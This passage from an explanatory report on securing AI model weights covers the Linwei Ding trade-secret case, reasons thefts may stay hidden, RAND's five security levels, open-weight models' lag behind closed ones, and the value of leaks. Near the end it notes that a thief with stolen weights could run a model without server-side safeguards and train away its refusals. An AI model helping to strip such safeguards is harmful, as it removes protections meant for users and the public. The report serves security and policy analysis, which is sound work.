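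The other case concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld that conviction but acquitted him of espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is evidence that insiders take valuable secrets from AI companies and that even a disorganised thief can succeed.

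### How much the lack of confirmed thefts means

The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files for anyone to download. A thief who wanted an advantage over other people would keep them secret. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and the developer cannot see the copy running on someone else's hardware. The developer could notice the copying only if its monitoring was working at the time.

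A developer that noticed a leak might also keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Before the OpenAI engineer's arrest, prosecutors asked a court to seal the case against him, arguing that he might flee if he learned of it.

If three thefts had occurred and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none became public. If each had a 90% chance of becoming public, that figure would be only 0.1%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that nobody has been posting the weights of leading closed models online, but it does little to rule out theft by governments.

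Anthropic accuses some Chinese developers of using thousands of false accounts to distill Claude. Their continued use of those accounts indirectly suggests that they did not have the current models' weights, since a company with the weights could have produced all the training text it wanted on its own computers. This evidence does not indicate whether anyone with other aims has stolen the weights.

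### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of how to protect model weights. RAND described weights as the product of a developer's investments in data, algorithms and computing power, so stealing them gives an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of the developer's work. It considered existing security frameworks a good foundation, but said developers and policymakers had no common way of describing how secure a model was.

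The study groups attackers by capability, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study then defines five security levels, which correspond roughly to the attackers a system could probably withstand.

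| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Developers do not publish ratings on this scale. In *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. A single rating can also mislead, because a company may protect one data centre better than another and a thief can target the weaker one.

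If the estimate is about right, these companies can keep out most ordinary criminals but cannot count on stopping a dishonest employee and have little protection against a determined government. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, which might reveal the theft. An intelligence agency would keep it secret, so the public is less likely to hear about the thefts that developers are least able to prevent.

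Higher security levels take time as well as money. Researchers use the weights every day for training and experiments, so each restriction on who can read or move the files may slow their work. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a May 2026 newsletter article, multipliercg says that developers' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. The SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt.

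Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat securing AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private businesses. One point in their favour is that a company pays for all of its own security, while the harm from a theft by a hostile state would fall largely on other people, so a company weighing only its own losses would spend too little.

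### How open models change the stakes

Stolen weights are worth less if a thief can legally download something nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

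The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. Three earlier open models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out, with no steady trend. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index in May and found an average gap of four months since the start of 2026.

Open models are further behind in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Despite trailing closed models, one open model, GLM 5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, Epoch AI's *Open-weight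 models* reported in October.

Uren (2026) concluded in a June cybersecurity newsletter that these advances made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos "moot". On this view, a leak would matter little because criminals will soon be able to download the same abilities. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and three allied countries had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, and Uren agreed with them that nobody could now reserve such abilities for well-meaning users.

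The earlier a model's weights leak, the more time a thief has before open models catch up. If open models match a closed model *D* days after its release, and its weights leak *t* days after release, the leak makes its abilities freely available *D* − *t* days early. The value of *t* is negative if the weights leak before release. The table sets *D* to Raschka's 64 days for general ability and to 165 days for hacking, about the middle of AISI's range of four to seven months.

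| When the weights leak | Time gained in general ability | Time gained in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after release | 4 days | 105 days |
| On the day of release | 64 days | 165 days |
| 90 days before release | 154 days | 255 days |

For a model that has been on sale for two months, the general advantage is almost gone, which supports Uren's argument for ordinary uses. For hacking, more than three months is long enough to matter, because defenders could have used that time to find and fix weaknesses.

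Unreleased models are the strongest case for continued secrecy. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score with private models before they released anything, so the gap between open models and the best closed ones is probably longer than 93 days, though outsiders cannot measure it. A developer that holds back a model because it is too dangerous may also never set a release date, and an open model that matches the withheld model's average score could still lack the ability that worried the developer.

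Restricted models raise a similar problem even after release. A thief with the weights of Mythos 5.2 could use the model without Anthropic's approval and without any safeguards that run separately on the company's servers. The thief could also weaken the model's built-in refusals through further training. People can do the same to an open model, but they would start with a less capable one.

Someone who stole a model's weights would still need hardware to run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. For leaked weights too, computing hardware is an obvious point to apply controls. An amateur would have to rent suitable machines, while a government or a large rival would probably have them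 already.
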